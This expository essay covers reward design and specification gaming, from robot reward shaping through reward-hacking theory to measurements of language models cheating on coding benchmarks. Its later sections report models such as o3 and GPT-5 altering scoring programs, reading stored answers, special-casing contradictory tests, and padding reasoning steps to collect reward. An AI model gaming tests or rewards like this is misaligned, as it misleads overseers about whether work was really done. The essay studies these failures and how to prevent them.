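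Trade-offs are even harder to specify with examples. A picture of a parcel on a doorstep doesn't show how much electricity the robot should use to deliver it ten minutes sooner. Fu and colleagues can express any such preference by setting the probability of an event to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is a negative reward. A penalty of 2 points becomes a probability of 0.14, and a penalty of 3 becomes 0.05. But someone then has to decide whether the penalty for using the electricity should be 2 points or 3, which means writing a reward function again. The discount factor already sets one such trade-off, between speed and reliability.

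### More examples, failed attempts and added rules

More varied examples work well against shared features when the variation is random. Suppose a scene has 1,000 irrelevant yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be present or absent in any example. With ten examples, about two of these features will be the same in all of them by chance. With twenty, the expected number is about 0.002. But if someone takes all the pictures in one kitchen, that kitchen will be in every picture, however many they take. The designer has to think of using other kitchens. More variety also doesn't solve the shelf problem, which comes from not knowing how often the user tried each option.

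Failed attempts can supply information that successes leave out. Zhang and colleagues train a network to estimate whether an action will lead to a given goal. If the agent aims for point B and ends up at C, its actions count as successes for C, as in hindsight replay. They also count as failures for B, to a degree that depends on how far C is from B. The designer doesn't have to write this distance measure, because the agent learns it from which states tend to occur within a few steps of each other.

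This negative feedback only teaches the agent that it missed the goal. To teach it about harm, Zhang and colleagues added a danger zone to the middle of a simple navigation task. Whenever an action would have entered the zone, they set that action's target for success to zero, whichever goal the agent was pursuing. In some versions they also blocked such actions during training. They then tested each setting for 5,000 episodes with all the interventions switched off. Almost all versions of the agent reached their goals accurately and stayed out of the zone's hazardous core. The researchers point out that this is not a formal safety guarantee.

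Zhang and colleagues also tested a rule that could not be specified as an end state, because the agent's final position was the same whether or not it obeyed. The agent had to cross a square from one corner to the opposite one, passing through a particular third corner on the way. They used a simple check on recorded paths to remove shortcuts from the success examples and to treat complete episodes that broke the rule as failures. Their agent learned the detour more reliably than two reward-based agents, which received a penalty on every step of an episode that broke the rule.

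If the state had recorded whether the agent had visited the third corner, the designer could have withheld the reward for reaching the goal until the agent had been there, so this comparison doesn't show that rewards are unsuited to such rules. Either way, the designer has to know the rule and write a test for it. Such a test is much simpler than most shaping formulas, since it has no weights to balance and gives no credit for partial progress, but it protects only against harms the designer has thought of.

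## What the study of specification gaming says about the choice

A rule that keeps an agent out of a danger zone helps only if someone has foreseen the danger. By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 cases in which a learning system did something its designer had not foreseen, and they used these cases to classify the causes of specification gaming. One cause is badly designed shaping, which they illustrate with the CoastRunners boat. The other causes can affect an agent that has never received a shaping reward.

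| Cause | Example | Would removing shaping help? |
|---|---|---|
| Badly designed shaping | A boat circles to hit the same targets | Yes, if the designer rewards finishing instead |
| Misstated outcome | A robot flips a brick instead of stacking it | Depends on what the reward was for |
| Fooled human judge | A robot hand only appears to grasp a ball | No |
| False assumption about the world | A simulated walker hooks its legs together and slides | No |
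| Influence on the reward itself | A traffic system nudges people toward easy destinations | No |

The traffic system is hypothetical, but the other four cases happened.

The sliding walker exploited a bug in its simulator, but Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is not limited to simulators. Designers make assumptions about the world, often without noticing, and an agent can exploit those that are false. Someone who trains a system to direct traffic may assume that the routing software has no security holes. Goal states rely on the same kind of assumption. The robot hand that threw its hammer at the nail, for instance, had been learning from success examples.

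The last cause, which researchers call reward tampering, arises because every specification exists somewhere in the world, as a file on a computer or as preferences in someone's head. A traffic system rewarded for satisfying users can give them good directions or influence where they want to go. A photograph of the finished job is also a file, so showing the agent a goal does not rule out tampering.

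### One flipped brick, two diagnoses

Krakovna and colleagues present the flipped brick as a misstated outcome, but in the original experiment it was a fault in a shaping reward. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Theirs is the five-term reward that Andrychowicz and colleagues cite as an example of how complicated shaping can get:

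| What the arm has achieved | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fingers around the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |
| Fingers approaching the first brick | 0 to 0.125, rising with closeness |
| Held brick approaching its place on the second | 0.25 to 0.5, rising with closeness |

The second term is meant to reward grasping. Popov and colleagues note that the brick can be 3 cm above the table only if the arm is holding it. At one stage of designing the reward, however, they measured the height from the wrong point on the brick. The arm could then raise that point by turning the brick over, and it collected the grasping reward without grasping anything. The reward was the same at any height above the threshold, so placing the brick upside down on top of the other one would have taken much more effort for the same grasping reward.

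In the stacking task, this term is a hint. An attempt lasts 150 steps, so a flipped brick earns at most 150 × 0.25 = 37.5 points from the term. Popov and colleagues report that policies with an average return above 100 stack reliably. With these weights, flipping is a local optimum that better exploration could overcome. A potential-based version of the term would also have left the best policy unchanged, whichever point on the brick the program measured.

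Popov and colleagues also trained the arm on grasping alone, where the only reward is 1 point for having the brick at least 3 cm above the table. If that task had contained the same measurement error, flipping the brick would have earned as much per step as lifting it and been easier to learn. The fault would then have been in the definition of success, which potentials cannot correct.

Whether a failure counts as bad shaping or a bad outcome measure can depend on the role of the faulty term, even if the line of code and the resulting behaviour are the same. This makes it hard to say what share of known failures shaping has caused.

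In the same project, shaping also helped the arm learn to stack. With a reward for stacking alone, the arm never learned the full task from the normal starting position. It learned to grasp with the two simpler shaped rewards, but it needed all five terms to learn to stack. When attempts instead began at random points along the path of an already trained policy, the arm learned from the stacking reward alone within a million steps in all ten runs. This method requires a policy or a person that can already do the task.

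### Gaming a reward for the end result

A robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and a person judged from camera images whether it had succeeded. It learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp. Krakovna and colleagues use this case to show that learning a reward from human feedback has its own weaknesses, although people often find it easier to recognise a good outcome than to define one. The failure came from misjudging the outcome, not from a badly weighted reward for progress, and the hand could probably have matched a goal image from the same camera in the same way.

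*Specification Gaming Examples*, the public list that Krakovna maintains, contains many more cases in which a program satisfied a test of the end result without doing the task:

| What the designer checked | What the program did |
|---|---|
| A block is at its target position on a table | Moved the table |
| A classifier trained on goal images reports success | Moved the arm in a peculiar way that earned a score of 1.0 |
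| A repaired sorting program produces a list in order | Produced an empty list |
| A program's output matches a stored file | Deleted the file and produced nothing |
| A wall sensor stays active | Pressed an object against it in a way that jammed it on |
| The player has not lost at Tetris | Paused the game forever |

The first two cases are direct evidence against the idea that goal states prevent gaming. The arm that moved the table had trained with hindsight replay, and the classifier had learned from pictures of the finished job, a green object on a red marker. The file that the program deleted held a correct example of the output, and deleting it was a simple case of tampering.

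A fuller description of the end result would have prevented some of these failures. The designer could have required that the table stay in place, or that the sorted list contain the same items as the original. But each requirement is easy to name only after someone has seen the failure. In the case of the deleted file, a better description of the output would not have been enough, because the program could have deleted that description too.

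The list is limited as evidence because several of the programs came from evolutionary search, not reinforcement learning, and most entries are only a sentence or two long. Contributors also pick striking failures, so the list can't show whether goals or shaped rewards go wrong more often. It does show that programs can game outcome-only objectives in practice. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reaches the same conclusion about language-model agents, where judging only the final state leaves the steps in between unconstrained.

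### When two rewards can disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a designer can safely train an agent on a proxy, a reward that stands in for what the designer really wants. They call two rewards hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

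Here $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and increasing the proxy return can never decrease the true return.

One example from this research is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point. If the proxy gives 1 point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, the proxy and the owner's values form a hackable pair, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which the owner values more. If the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable. When this proxy ranks one set of clean rooms above another, their scores differ by at least 1 point, and the kitchen it leaves out is worth only 1 point, so the owner never prefers the lower-ranked set.

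This safety depends on the robot either cleaning a room or not. Suppose it can also leave things to chance:

| Policy | Proxy (attic and bedroom) | True value (all three rooms) |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean the attic and nothing else | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the attic nine times in ten, and always the kitchen | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The proxy now gives the worse policy a higher score. A policy that does slightly worse in the attic can do much better in the kitchen, so leaving the kitchen out of the proxy is no longer harmless.

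Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Their result covers any environment with finitely many states and actions where the agent may use any stochastic policy, meaning one that can choose its actions at random. In such an environment, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies in the same order.

The main idea of the proof is that a policy's return is a weighted sum. Let $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. Then

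$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

If the policy can make random choices, the designer can shift these visit counts slightly in any direction the environment permits. Each reward's return rises fastest in one direction. If that direction is the same for both rewards, both rewards rank all policies the same way. Otherwise, some small shift raises one return and lowers the other, as moving effort from the attic to the kitchen did.

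Considering only good policies does not avoid the problem, because the theorem still holds for the set of policies whose return is within any fixed margin of the best. It also holds for policies that are almost, but not completely, deterministic.

This result no longer holds when the agent has only a finite set of policies to choose from, such as all the policies that never act at random. For these sets, Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward forms an unhackable pair with some other reward that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the original statement omitted. The policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line, which excludes only unusual cases. For example, the visit counts of two policies always lie on one line, and any reward that distinguishes the two must either rank them as the original reward does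 or reverse that ranking.

Even where unhackable partners exist, they may not be the rewards a designer wants. In a world with two states and two actions, there are four deterministic policies. If a reward ranks all four differently, a simpler reward can treat two of them as equally good, but none can treat three as equal without treating all four as equal. A designer therefore could not write a simpler reward that counts one policy as success and the other three as equal failures. The result is about whether unhackable partners exist, and the cleaning robot shows that checking whether a particular omission is safe takes some care.

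### A goal is also a proxy

A reward of 1 in the goal state and 0 elsewhere is still a reward, so the theorem applies to it as long as some policies spend more time at the goal than others. This reward and the designer's true objective are an unhackable pair only if the designer ranks policies exactly by the discounted share of time they spend at the goal. If the designer also cares about anything else, such as damage or energy, they will prefer some policy to another that earns more reward.

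Suppose a robot arm can place a block gently, which works in 90% of attempts, or flick it, which works in 95% but cracks the block in 20%. The designer gives 1 point for a success and takes away 2 for a crack. This example ignores discounting.

| Policy | Reward for the goal | Value to the designer |
|---|---|---|
| Place the block gently | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Flick it | 0.95 | 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 |

An agent that maximises the reward for the goal will choose the flick. This reward has no shaping term to remove, so the designer has to include the cracks in the objective or prevent the flick in some other way.

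A goal can also hide differences among successes. Skalse and colleagues show that a reward with a sharp cutoff and a bell-shaped reward can be a hackable pair, although the first looks like a simplified version of the second. In the pushing task, a box within 7 centimetres of the target counted as a success. If the designer values closeness according to a bell-shaped curve, $\exp(-x^2/50)$, where $x$ is the distance in centimetres, a policy that always stops 6 centimetres away succeeds every time but is worth only 0.49 to the designer. A policy that stops on target in half its attempts and 8 centimetres away in the rest succeeds only half the time but is worth 0.64 on average.

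Skalse and colleagues conclude from their theorem that rewarding an agent for a narrow task risks behaviour that conflicts with people's wider values. If those values are the true reward, the narrow reward is a hackable proxy for them.

However, the theorem doesn't favour sparse rewards over dense ones. Adding potential-based shaping to a correct sparse reward produces an equivalent dense reward, which passes even this strict test. A sparse reward fails the test if it specifies the wrong goal.

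Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability "arguably too strict". Under it, a dish-washing robot's reward is hackable if some policy would leave the dishes dirty but solve climate change, because the designer would prefer that policy even though it earns less reward. The robot is unlikely to find such a policy, so this mismatch between the reward and the designer's preferences is harmless. The definition also ignores how large a mismatch is and how likely training is to find it, so hackability shows only that gaming is possible. They suggest using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then testing the policy before using it. The same advice applies to policies trained on a goal.

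### Do better agents game more?

Krakovna and colleagues warn that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution to a slightly wrong objective, while a weaker algorithm may miss it and end up closer to the intended task. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this idea in four simulated settings: traffic control, epidemic response, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. For each setting they wrote a true reward and one or more flawed proxies, for a total of nine proxies. They then trained agents of different sizes on the proxies and measured each agent's return under both the proxy and the true reward.

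In one traffic task, cars from a side road have to merge onto a highway, and a learned policy controls some of the cars. The true objective is a short average commute, but the proxy is a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge with only a slight disturbance to the other cars. Larger ones stopped their cars on the side road so that the highway traffic never had to slow down. Suppose ten cars all drive at 20 metres per second when one of them merges. If that car stops instead and the other nine drive at 25, the average speed rises to 22.5, but the stopped car never finishes its commute.

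In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, the behaviour changed suddenly at a certain size, so a designer who had tested only smaller agents would have had little warning. In the traffic setting, agents that could control their acceleration more precisely also earned a lower true reward, though their proxy reward was about the same.

Pan and colleagues also sorted the proxies by type of error:

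| Error in the proxy | Cases | True reward fell with size |
|---|---|---|
| Right quantities, wrong weights | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong quantity for the same concept | 4 | 3 |
| Right quantity, measured in too few places | 1 | 1 |

Wrong weights are the typical risk of a reward with many terms, but a designer can choose the wrong quantity even when the reward has a single term. The counts suggest that cutting the number of terms does not remove the more dangerous error. Nine hand-made cases are too few to establish this, though, and increasing an agent's size is only one way to make it more capable. In a Riverraid case listed as unharmed in the table, training for longer eventually lowered the true reward.

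Greater skill can also raise the true reward. In another Riverraid task, the proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. Some agents, however, found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it was safe.

Later evidence comes mostly from language models and is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) found that reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170% in four pairs of models. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that, in one coding environment, gaming appeared only above a certain model size. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that gaming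 persisted in models of up to 14 billion parameters. But *SpecBench* (2026) found that stronger coding models gamed their tests less, although even the strongest gamed them to some extent.

These results can be reconciled if capability has two effects. A stronger language model is better at finding loopholes, but it may also be better at working out what the designer meant, which is how *SpecBench* explains its finding. A robot policy that starts from random numbers has no knowledge of what people usually want, so only the first effect applies to it. For such agents, better algorithms for learning from goals would make specifying the goal correctly more important, because an arm has to move the block before it can discover that flicking it works.

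### Staying close to known behaviour

Pan and colleagues found gaming even where the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) build on this finding in *Correlated Proxies*. They consider Skalse and colleagues' concept of unhackability too restrictive to describe the proxies people use, and instead call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that some existing "base" policy encounters. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the base policy.

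In the traffic task, the base policy imitates human drivers. When people drive normally, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. The correlation no longer holds once the agent starts parking cars on the side road, because human drivers rarely do that.

This suggests subtracting from the proxy reward a penalty for visiting situations that the base policy rarely visits. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, with a suitable penalty, an improvement in the penalised proxy guarantees a minimum improvement in the true reward. A weaker correlation requires a stronger penalty. In experiments that included Pan and colleagues' traffic, epidemic and insulin settings, the method prevented gaming and still improved on the base policy.

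The penalty is harder to combine with learning from a single goal. If the base policy never places the lid, its reward for the goal is always 0, and there is no correlation to measure. The designer would first need a policy that sometimes succeeds. The penalty would also discourage unfamiliar solutions, good or bad, and Nimonkar and colleagues want to give agents only a goal so that the agents can find such solutions.

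### What fewer terms can and cannot do

This research gives some support to the case against shaping, because each hand-written term is another place to make a mistake. If each term independently has a 10% chance of containing a harmful error, the chance that a reward has no such error falls from 90% with one term to 59% with five.

That calculation assumes the deleted terms were only hints. If a term describes part of the task, such as a penalty for cracking the block, deleting it creates an error. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell on proxies that leave out some features that matter. Under certain assumptions, including that resources spent on one feature are unavailable for the others, optimising such a proxy can drive the true reward arbitrarily low.

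Popov and colleagues report three unexpected failures they met while designing the reward for the brick-stacking arm. The arm flipped the brick, gripped it in a way that made stacking impossible, or held on to it because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. All three came from rewards for intermediate steps, so a reward for stacked bricks alone would have avoided them. But the designer would still have needed a test for "stacked" that an upside-down brick could not pass, and another way to get the arm to its first success.

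## Step rewards and outcome checks in training language models

The brick-stacking arm exploited its rewards for intermediate steps. Developers who use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason face a similar choice between rewarding each step of the model's written solution and checking only the final result.

### One maths problem, two kinds of reward

Suppose a ticket costs 40 euros after a 20% discount, and the model has to work out the full price. A correct solution might have three steps:

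1. The discounted price is 80% of the full price.
2. The full price is therefore 40 ÷ 0.8.
3. This equals 50 euros.

An outcome check compares the final answer with the known answer, 50, and gives 1 point for a match and 0 for anything else. For programming tasks, the check is usually a set of unit tests, which run the model's code and compare the results with the expected ones. With step rewards, each of the three lines gets its own score, usually from a second model, called a process reward model, that has learned to estimate whether a step is correct.

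The two methods can score the same solution differently. A model might write that the discount was 20% of 40, that this is 10, and that the full price was therefore 50. The method and the arithmetic are both wrong, but the errors cancel and the answer passes the outcome check. A good step scorer would give the first lines low scores. It would also give some credit to a solution that goes wrong only in the last line, while an outcome check would give that solution none.

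An outcome check is a sparse reward that tests a model's answer rather than showing it an example of the goal state. A robot that sees a picture of a closed box still has to learn how to close one, but a language model that sees the correct answer can just copy it, so the training program has to hide the answer. Evidence from algorithms that learn from a visible goal, such as contrastive learning, therefore does not apply directly to outcome checks.

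### Why DeepSeek did without a step scorer

The Chinese company DeepSeek explains its choice of outcome checks in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes the reasoning model of that name. An early version, R1-Zero, earned one reward for a correct answer or for code that passed its tests, and another for using the required format. For each question it wrote 16 solutions, and the algorithm compared each solution's reward $r_i$ with those of the whole group:

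$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training makes solutions with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. Ignoring the format reward, if 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, each correct one has an $A_i$ of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question, like a robot that never receives its sparse reward.

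R1-Zero had a head start because it was built on a large model that already solved 15.6% of the problems in a difficult maths competition. Training raised this to 77.9%. Two smaller models that DeepSeek had tried earlier did not improve meaningfully on such problems.

DeepSeek gives three reasons for not using a step scorer:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step.
- It is hard to determine whether a step is correct. Labels from other models may be too unreliable, and people cannot label enough steps by hand.
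- A model in training will learn to exploit a learned scorer. Retraining the scorer takes extra computing power and complicates the whole process.

The last reason applies to any learned scorer, including one that looks only at final answers. DeepSeek avoided learned scorers of both steps and final answers for reasoning tasks. It did use learned scorers to make the final R1 model more helpful and less harmful, but it limited the preference-based rewards to the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 training steps because it had found that the model could learn to game them if they were used for longer.

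*DeepSeek-R1* also says that these setbacks do not prove that step scorers can't work. They were good at picking the best of several finished solutions and at guiding the search for a solution. In both uses, the model isn't training on the scores, so it can't learn to exploit them.

Checking only the result also had a drawback. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and occasionally mixed English and Chinese within one solution. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language, although this slightly lowered performance. Like a penalty for jerky movements, this reward defines part of the desired behavior and doesn't only guide the model toward correct answers.

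### How models collect points for steps

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of adding step scores to a reward for the correct answer. To train the step scorer, they had another model complete each partial solution eight times. If any attempt reached the correct answer, they labelled the latest step as correct. This labelling may explain what went wrong, since a pointless step usually doesn't prevent a model from reaching the correct answer and so would usually be labelled correct.

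The model learned to write many pointless steps. When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it produced steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored above 0.9 but did nothing to work out the answer. Later steps consisted of a single word or an emoji and scored lower, but still above zero. The whole response earned 146.42 points, while a correct answer was worth 5. Like the boat circling the lagoon, the model could keep collecting points without getting closer to finishing.

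Adding up the scores encourages this kind of padding, but models can exploit other ways of combining them too. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes models that split simple operations into many small steps when their reward depended partly on the share of steps that were correct. If one step in four is wrong, the share is 75%, but splitting each of the three correct steps into nine raises it to 27 out of 28, or 96%. With another version of the reward, models put the entire solution into a single step to score 1 out of 1. Both tricks work because the model decides where a step begins and ends, a problem related to DeepSeek's first objection.

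*Stop Summation* (2025) scores a solution by its worst step, so adding more good steps can't raise the score. But an unsuitable way of comparing responses penalised those with more steps, and the model learned to write one enormous step. In another case, the model produced meaningless text with no solution after it. This text received a high score because each step was scored regardless of whether anything followed.

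Padding also appears outside maths. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques and rewarded it when they resembled critiques written by people. Late in training, the model repeated identical critiques, and its step reward rose while its outcome reward fell. In response, the researchers instructed the judging model to check for repetition first.

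In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), an agent that edits videos earned step rewards for useful habits such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on its work. The agent eventually overused these habits and often ran out of allowed interactions before committing to a final result. The steps were sensible in themselves, so scoring them more accurately might not have helped.

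### Capping and differencing the scores

Gao and colleagues propose two fixes. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold from every score and caps the result at zero. With a threshold of 0.85, a pointless step that scores 0.95 receives a reward of 0, and a step that scores 0.2 receives −0.65.

The other repair, Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the score of the next step. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets none because the outcome check already covers it. Suppose the three steps of the ticket solution score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. Their rewards add up to

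$$(0.9-0.8)+0.8+0=0.9$$

If the model inserts two pointless steps that score 0.95 each after the first step, the total becomes

$$(0.9-0.95)+(0.95-0.95)+(0.95-0.8)+0.8+0=0.9$$

Adding up the raw scores would have given 2.6 points for the short solution and 4.5 for the padded one. With Delta, every score except the first cancels. This is how potential-based shaping works, with the negative of the score as the potential and no discounting.

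The resemblance is inexact because potential-based shaping leaves only the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't influence, while Delta leaves the score of the first step, which the model writes. From any later step, the remaining reward is that step's own score plus the reward for a correct answer. A high-scoring step can therefore be worth writing even if it makes a correct answer less likely. Its score can add at most 1 point, as much as a 20-percentage-point increase in the chance of earning 5 points for the answer. The designer could get the theorem's exact form by rewarding the change in score since the previous step, starting with a score for the question itself and setting the final score to zero.

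Gao and colleagues compared these rewards on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, using the same small model and algorithm throughout:

| Reward during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.9% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% |
| Correct answer and raw step scores | 11.2% |
| Correct answer and Clip | 30.3% |
| Correct answer and Delta | 30.7% |
| Correct answer, Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

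The figure for raw scores comes from the first of five passes through the training data, because accuracy fell badly in later passes. The repairs prevented this collapse, but even together they added less than one percentage point to the model's accuracy with the outcome check alone. Across six models, the combination did better than the outcome check alone on almost every measure. In its most reliable mode, the strongest of these models improved only from 83.30% before training to 83.38% after it.

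*Cliff* (2026) uses the position of the first mistake and limits how much credit a wrong solution can earn. Suppose a correct solution is 300 words long, the maximum length is 1,000 words, and each word in a correct solution earns 1 unit of credit. If each word before the first mistake in a wrong solution earned 0.4 units, a long wrong solution could earn 400 units, more than the correct solution's 300. Keeping the fraction below 300/1,000 = 0.3 prevents this. Ruling out any gain from lengthening a wrong solution requires a much smaller fraction, so the main experiments set it to zero. *Cliff* notes that such a gain isn't always a fault, since a longer wrong solution may contain more genuine reasoning before the mistake.

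### Where step rewards have helped

In the result most favourable to step rewards, *ScalePRM* reports that a model trained with a step scorer did better on competition-level maths than one trained by checking answers against known solutions. The step scorer had learned from artificial data, without known answers. If this result holds more widely, step scorers could be most useful where no answer key exists. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that checking against a known answer works well for short, definite answers but not for tasks like long-form writing.

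Step rewards can also help early in training and then be phased out, leaving only the outcome check. When the weight on step rewards stayed fixed, the video-editing agent's outcome reward began to fall after the 30th update. When the researchers instead reduced this weight to zero between updates 20 and 30, there was less gaming. The agent kept the habits it had learned, reasoned at greater length and reflected more often. After update 30 it trained on the outcome reward alone, so step rewards no longer affected which behaviour earned the most reward.

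### Passing tests without solving the task

Language models can also game outcome checks, and several groups have measured how often. Most of their figures come from evaluations, where the model receives no reward, but the tests resemble those developers use for training.

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a non-profit organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 gamed the score in 0.7% of its runs on a set of software tasks called HCAST. On another set, RE-Bench, it did so more than 43 times as often. On one RE-Bench task, o3 gamed the score in every run, for example by altering the scoring program or finding the stored answer. METR suspects the difference between the two sets is partly because o3 could see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, though those tasks may also have been harder.

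Unlike the CoastRunners agent, which had no concept of a race, o3 seemed able to recognize what the user intended. After it produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Rogero reports from METR's figures that on one task, o3 planned to game the score in 80% of runs with the original instructions and in 95% when told to use only methods the designer had probably intended. With 20 runs for each, the increase could be chance, but there is no sign that the clearer instructions helped.

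*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures gaming without anyone having to judge each case. It alters the unit tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, which models are told to follow. An honest solution always fails, so every pass is a case of cheating. One version changes a single expected result, and the other adds a test that contradicts an existing one.

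GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks with one changed result from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, but only 2.9% of those from LiveCodeBench, which has shorter programming problems. It passed 54% of the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests. These rates measure how often a model cheats when honest work can't succeed, and it probably cheats less often on ordinary tasks.

In contrast to METR's experience with o3, stricter instructions sometimes greatly reduced cheating. On the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, they lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. The strictest instructions told the model to stop and explain the problem if it found a faulty test. On the harder SWE-bench tasks, stricter instructions lowered the rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting GPT-5 end the attempt and ask for human help lowered it further, from 54% to 9%.

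On ordinary tasks, someone has to decide whether a pass was earned. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, used language models to examine 3,810 runs that had passed their tests. They counted a run as a violation only if there was evidence of a specific trick, that the model used it knowingly, and that it affected the grade or was meant to. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, they found the following:

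| Model | Passed tasks with a violation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 of 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36 of 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4 of 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2 of 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71 of 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 96 | 0% |

A task counts as having a violation if any passing attempt involved one. The setups, including what the models could access, differed between runs, so Luo and colleagues treat the figures as descriptions, not fixed properties of the models. A model that stops cheating may fail a task, which then drops out of the count, but this explains little of the fall from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Fable 5 had violations in 67% of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed. The rates were much lower on another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, where GPT-5.6 Sol had violations in 13% of the tasks.

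A model can also fall short without breaking any rule. *SpecBench* gives coding agents visible tests that check each feature separately, then runs hidden tests that combine the features. The leading agents all passed essentially every visible test but did worse on the hidden ones. The gap grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. *SpecBench* treats this gap as a measure of gaming, though ordinary bugs probably account for some of it.

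### When one decision changes the score

For some models, how evaluators treat cheating affects the result more than anything else. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup.

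| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but warns that none of these figures is a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Counting cheating attempts as failures may understate those capabilities, since the model might have succeeded without cheating. Excluding those attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

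### Tests that reject correct solutions

An outcome check can also fail good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems from a version of SWE-bench that experts had already screened for faults. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% turned out to have serious flaws:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow. One required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned.
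- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide, in that they checked for things the description didn't ask for. In one case they covered three separate bugs, but the description covered one.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI chose these problems because o3 did not solve them consistently, so the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark is probably lower. The 82 flawed problems it found make up 16% of the benchmark's 500, but it did not audit the problems outside this group.

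In training, a test that is too narrow would penalise correct work. Suppose 4 of 16 solutions are correct, but only one happens to use the function name that the test requires. Under DeepSeek's formula, that solution scores about 3.9, while the other three correct solutions score about −0.3, the same as the wrong ones. The model would learn to guess the name as well as to fix the bug.

The same benchmark also passed models that may not have worked out the solution. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks, which shows that it had seen that material in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included a detail from the software's release notes that the tests required but the task description left out.

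OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later audited it in a similar way. In reporting the second audit, OpenAI noted that the best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months.

### Repairing the check

Auditors usually have to look at how a model passed a check to tell whether it did so legitimately, and an outcome check ignores this. Using their judgment as a reward would bring back the problem of learned scorers. METR warns that if developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, they also encourage it to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. It suggests using the monitor to find loopholes and then closing them in the scoring program.

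Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero, but the models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them and preserved performance on the original tasks, but did not prevent other ways of cheating.

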